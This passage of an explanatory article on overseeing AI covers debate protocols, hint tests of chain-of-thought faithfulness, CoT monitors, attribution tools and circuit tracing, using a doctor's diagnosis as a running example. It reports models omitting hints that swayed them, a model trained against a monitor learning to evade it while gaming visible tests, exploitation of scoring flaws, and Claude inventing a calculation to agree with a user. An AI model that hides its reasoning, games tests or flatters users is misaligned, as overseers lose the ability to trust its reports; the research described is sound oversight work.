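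In the full protocol, *t* comes from Bob's estimates for the next level of claims, and a person judges only the last claim. Larger rewards at each level ensure that an honest Alice eventually profits from any lie Bob tells. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, with only moderately more computation than Alice, Bob can choose probabilities whose errors she can't exploit. The 2016 argument for informed oversight required a similar condition, that the agent can't predict the overseer's mistakes. Bob can meet this condition without knowing the answer to any individual claim.

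The drawback of this protection is that Bob can also doubt honest arguments. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is *stable*, which means that small doubts about the individual claims can't cause a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability *ρε* of changing, for some modest number *ρ*. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority means discrediting at least 100 of the 400, or a quarter, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true is less stable. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong at once, the conclusion is wrong half the time, so *ρ* is 10.

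Stability affects how strongly training can reward honesty. With *d* further levels of claims below the first, an honest Alice earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. With three further levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the argument with ten essential claims. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so practical debates would have to split problems into very few parts.

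An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers found and fixed. The corrected theorem shows that good strategies exist for both sides, but not that training will find them, and it assumes that people judge the final, smallest claims correctly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also raises the concern that honest debaters may still disclose information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

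This kind of debate is poorly suited to showing that a painting is original. An honest painter could divide the million pictures into ten groups and claim that none of the groups contains a source. Like the claims about factors, these must all be true for the painting to be original, so *ρ* equals the number of groups. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol takes less work than checking the full argument only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of groups. The painter would need a more stable argument, such as one built on many independent pieces of evidence about how the picture was made, none of them essential.

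## Tracing an answer through logs, reasoning and training data

A doctor describes a patient's symptoms to an AI model, mentions that a colleague suspects sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease), and asks for a diagnosis. The model correctly answers "sarcoidosis" and gives its reasons. The doctor still needs to know whether the model reached the diagnosis from the symptoms or followed the colleague, because if it followed the colleague, its answer isn't a second opinion.

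Suppose the colleague and the model are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, and they name the same wrong disease in a quarter of the cases where both are wrong, a diagnosis they agree on is 98 per cent likely to be right. If the model repeats whatever the colleague suspects, they always agree, and the diagnosis is only 80 per cent likely to be right.

### What a log can rule out

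An action log lists the files an agent opened, the searches it made and the programs it ran. If the colleague's opinion is in a separate note and the log shows that the model never opened it, the model didn't copy from the note. If the model opened the note only after writing its diagnosis, the note can't have influenced the diagnosis. An overseer can draw both conclusions without understanding how the model works.

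A record that the model did open the note is much weaker evidence, because the model may have ignored the opinion in it. In the doctor's case, the opinion is in the prompt, so a log can only confirm that the model received it.

A log doesn't show what a model memorised in training, as Christiano pointed out about paintings. If the model had learned from a published report of a nearly identical patient, it could recall the diagnosis without looking anything up.

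### How often models mention a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the model followed the colleague, its chain of thought might show this. Researchers test this by adding hints to questions and checking whether the model mentions a hint that changed its answer.

The best-known test of whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports its main results. When a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this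 less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model had acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and were not consistently higher for larger models.

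A second method of counting gave different results. It searched for telltale phrases, then asked three other models about the chains that contained none.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
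| A tag in the question's data gave this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's hint probably comes from chains that mention the professor but don't acknowledge relying on the hint. The phrase search counts any such mention, while Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A doctor who reads "a colleague suspects sarcoidosis, but I will go through the symptoms" still doesn't know whether the model followed the colleague's hint. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

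These differences also make it hard to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of influential hints in Young's test, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed.

A rough keyword count found that the models mentioned hints in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they know. That may be too strong, since a final answer is usually short and about the subject of the question. But the gap still means the doctor should read the chain of thought if she can.

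### Is leaving out the hint dishonest?

No chain of thought can describe everything that happens in a neural network. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests mistake some incomplete explanations for false ones. They took chains that didn't mention an influential hint and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time, so those chains had contributed to the answer even though they omitted the hint.

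They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain without appearing in it. The colleague's suspicion might prompt the model to look for signs of sarcoidosis, list several and base its diagnosis on the list. The list would then be a real reason for the diagnosis, but the doctor would still lack an independent opinion if the model would have made a different list without the suggestion.

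In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains for the same question. With the professor's hint, one small Google model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the omissions came from a lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its chains would have about the same chance, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and a doctor who read one of those chains would usually see no mention of the hint. For hints in the question's data or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. Lack of space also doesn't fit well with the 2025 finding that chains that didn't mention the hint were longer.

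Hint tests detect only some of the ways in which a chain of thought can mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three, which need different tests:

| Problem | What it would mean for the diagnosis | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on sarcoidosis at once, then writes reasons for it | Add a hint that changes the answer and see whether the model mentions it |
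| Scaffolding | Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter the chain and see whether the answer changes as expected |
| Hidden coding | The choice of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the chain and see whether the model does worse |

### Why correct answers are harder to trace

Young had good reason to use wrong hints, because when a model switches from a right answer to the wrong one a hint suggests, the hint is the obvious cause. The doctor's model, however, gave a correct diagnosis, which it might have reached anyway.

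She could estimate the colleague's influence by asking the model repeatedly, with and without the colleague's opinion. Suppose it correctly diagnoses sarcoidosis in 20 of 100 attempts without the opinion and in 80 of 100 with it. If the opinion never causes the model to miss the diagnosis, 60 of the 80 correct answers depended on the colleague and 20 did not, but she can't tell from the counts which ones.

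This also makes it hard to measure how well a *monitor*, usually a second AI model that reads the chain of thought, can detect the influence. Suppose the monitor flags 48 of the 80 diagnoses as influenced. If all 48 are among the 60 that depended on the colleague, it detected 80 per cent of those 60. But if it wrongly flagged all 20 of the others, it detected only 28 of the 60, or 47 per cent.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved a general version of this result. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the chances of the hinted answer without and with the hint, and let $R = (p_1-p_0)/p_1$. If the monitor flags a share $q$ of the hinted answers, then the share $c$ that it detects of those the hint really caused satisfies

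$$\max\left(0, \frac{q+R-1}{R}\right) \le c \le \min\left(1, \frac{q}{R}\right)$$

Here *R* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.6, which gives the same range of 47 to 80 per cent. The result holds even if the hint sometimes stops the model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. Running more attempts doesn't make the two limits meet. They do meet if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, which is more realistic for a wrong answer than for a right one.

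The upper limit matches a measure OpenAI researchers had already been using, so that measure can make monitoring look better than it is. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, training raised a small model's score by 12.45 points under the upper limit but lowered it by 6.22 points under the lower limit.

The doctor could more simply ask for the diagnosis without mentioning the colleague. This is better than trying to detect the influence afterwards, but it works only for hints that the overseer knows about and can remove.

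### When a model has to reason in writing

Chains of thought are more reliable evidence when the model can't do the task without them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the *transformer*, the design used by nearly all advanced language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can't reach an earlier one unless the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A long enough sequence of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the text.

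On easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its reasoning without needing to, and that tendency could weaken. Following a colleague's suggestion takes very little computation, so the doctor's question is one of the harder ones to answer from written reasoning. A plan for a complicated cyberattack would be easier to spot there, although the model might still leave out the incriminating part.

Monitors have worked well in practice. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o, given only a simple prompt, was very effective at catching an advanced model exploiting flaws in its scoring during training. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and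 letting the monitor read its reasoning about them also helped substantially in many tests. The doctor could ask the model how the colleague's opinion had affected the diagnosis. The useful part would be the model's reasoning before it replied, rather than the reply itself, as in a confession.

This evidence is weaker for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they are shorter and sometimes empty. In most tests the difference shrank or disappeared when the chains were equally long. In one exception, which closely resembles the doctor's case, a patient's opinion included in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.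 This is the reverse of what Young found in older models, so the doctor would need to read both the reasoning and the answer.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes two proposed explanations for the decline. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing. Or Astra may use a *looped* design, which passes each token through the same layers several times, allowing more reasoning between words. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed that Astra works this way. If the loop is responsible, Korbak and colleagues' argument still applies, but to fewer tasks.

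Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has also found its newest model harder to monitor, though the model's reasoning remains legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns. They add that outside testers have found that a laboratory's monitoring does not cover all of its AI activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

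### Training can hide the evidence

Suppose a developer penalises a model for writing in its chain of thought that it followed a colleague. The model can avoid the penalty by reasoning independently or by no longer mentioning the colleague, and the second is easier to learn.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case by training a small model to write programs that passed visible tests. A monitor read the model's reasoning during training, and the model learned to evade the monitor. Many of the programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of these.

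They then trained the model again to make its reasoning more informative about its output. For example, the model might make four attempts at a problem, each producing a chain of thought and a program. If one program has a probability of 0.8 given its own chain of thought and 0.2 given each of the other three, the average is 0.35, and its chain gets a reward proportional to log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. A vague chain that suits all four programs equally well gets no reward. The developers don't have to specify which misbehaviour they are looking for, and the model gets no feedback from a monitor, so it can't use that feedback to learn to fool one.

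After this training, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the faulty programs, a large recovery that still left most of them undetected, and wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the others. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised detection only to 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the improvement. The method is less suited to the doctor's question, because an invented list of symptoms makes "sarcoidosis" just as predictable as an honest admission does, so both could earn the same reward. Fu and colleagues similarly object that the reward may encourage information unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect.

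Pressure to save money can have a milder effect on reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to reason more briefly, the average score for how complete and readable its reasoning was on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56 per cent of this loss while keeping 80 per cent of the savings.

Developers have also scored chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI let the models that assigned rewards see the reasoning of some recent models during training. OpenAI found no clear sign of damage, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8 per cent of the training episodes for three of its models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating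 inadequate processes* argues that such accidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. Later models may inherit the problem if they learn from the earlier models' reasoning.

### A calculation that ran backwards

An overseer who doesn't trust the written reasoning can try to examine the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, a user asked for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed that the answer was 4.

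The researchers found that Claude had started from the user's 4, although the reasoning looks like an ordinary calculation. It divided 4 by 5 to find the cosine it needed, then presented 0.8 as a cosine it had calculated. When they asked it a similar question with the square root of 0.64, which is much easier, it did calculate the root as it claimed.

If the angle is in degrees, 4 happens to be correct, because the cosine is about 0.92 and 5 × 0.92 is 4.6. An overseer who marked only the final answer would then have approved it. (In radians the cosine is about 0.76, and the answer is 3.)

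Single units in a neural network are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The method, called *circuit tracing*, therefore uses *features*, patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular number. In outline, the researchers trained a second network to imitate much of the model's internal calculation using these features. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and drew the result as a graph. They could then suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

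Unlike repeated questioning, circuit tracing can provide evidence about a single answer. If the graph shows a strong path from the colleague's suspicion to "sarcoidosis", and suppressing that path changes the diagnosis, the doctor has good reason to think the suspicion influenced it. It may not have been the only cause, since a model can use a hint and the symptoms together.

The absence of such a path would be much less convincing, because the second network imitates the model imperfectly and the graph leaves out part of the computation. The graph also doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on, so the doctor couldn't use it to learn why the model paid attention to the colleague. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take hours of expert work, so the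 method was far from practical for checking long chains of thought about thousands of patients. Korbak and colleagues cite the study as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete, but they also say that such methods need further breakthroughs to become reliable tools for overseeing agents.

### Finding the words in the training data

If the doctor leaves out the colleague's opinion and still gets "sarcoidosis", the model may be recalling a published case. Somebody has to search the training data to check this.

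*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The tool works with OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all the training data. For the largest of these models, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool can search so much text because its developers sort the text in advance. In effect, they take the passage that runs from each token to the end of the data and arrange all these passages in alphabetical order, as in a dictionary. To find a phrase, the tool checks the middle of the list to see which half the phrase belongs in, then does the same with that half, and so on. About 43 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. If the whole phrase isn't in the list, the entry that shares the most opening words with it is next to where the phrase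 would have been.

The tool does this from every position in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, judging by the frequency of their words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches and finds up to ten documents for each. The search takes about four and a half seconds.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition. One line of its solution calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, and the same line appeared in its training data. OLMo may have memorised the line, or it may have learned a general method that produces it. Anyone who knows the standard formula would write something very similar.

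Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret the documents as causes of the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) claims more than this warning allows when it says that the tool makes it possible to attribute memorised content. Its example is a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, with matches that include her date of birth. Many websites give such facts in the same words, so a match doesn't show which page the model learned from, or whether it needed any particular page.

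A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because a model can reuse a source in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short fragments that many programs shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. If the model had paraphrased a case report, the report would be hard to find for the same reason.

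### Estimating what a document changed

To find out whether a particular training document caused an answer, developers could retrain the model without that document and check whether it still gives the same answer. Doing this for billions of documents would take too much computation. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining.

The calculation is similar to the one for subliminal learning. Let $g_d$ list how the log-probability of a document changes with each of the model's weights, and let $g_a$ be the same list for the answer. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the document changes the weights by $\eta\, g_d$. The log-probability of the answer then rises by about

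$$\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_d)$$

A large positive value means that learning the document also made the answer more likely, even if the two share no words. Full influence functions add a correction for how the rest of the training data would pull the weights back. Liu and colleagues say these functions take too much computation to use on trillions of tokens, which is why OLMoTrace matches text instead.

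*TRAK* (2023) presents an estimate that takes less computation and describes a way to test it. Researchers train a language model further on a collection of abstracts and keep only the facts that it gets right afterwards but not before, since it probably learned these from the collection. The method then has to find the abstracts that express each fact. However, the model may not have learned a fact from an abstract that states it, so a method that correctly identified another abstract as the cause would score lower.

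Repetition in the training data also makes influence harder to trace. If 500 case reports describe the same signs of sarcoidosis, removing any one of them would probably leave the diagnosis unchanged, even though together they taught the model to recognise the disease. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, a draft whose ideas were already in published papers might likewise show little separate influence even if the model had learned from it. An auditor would have to estimate the effect of removing whole groups of documents.
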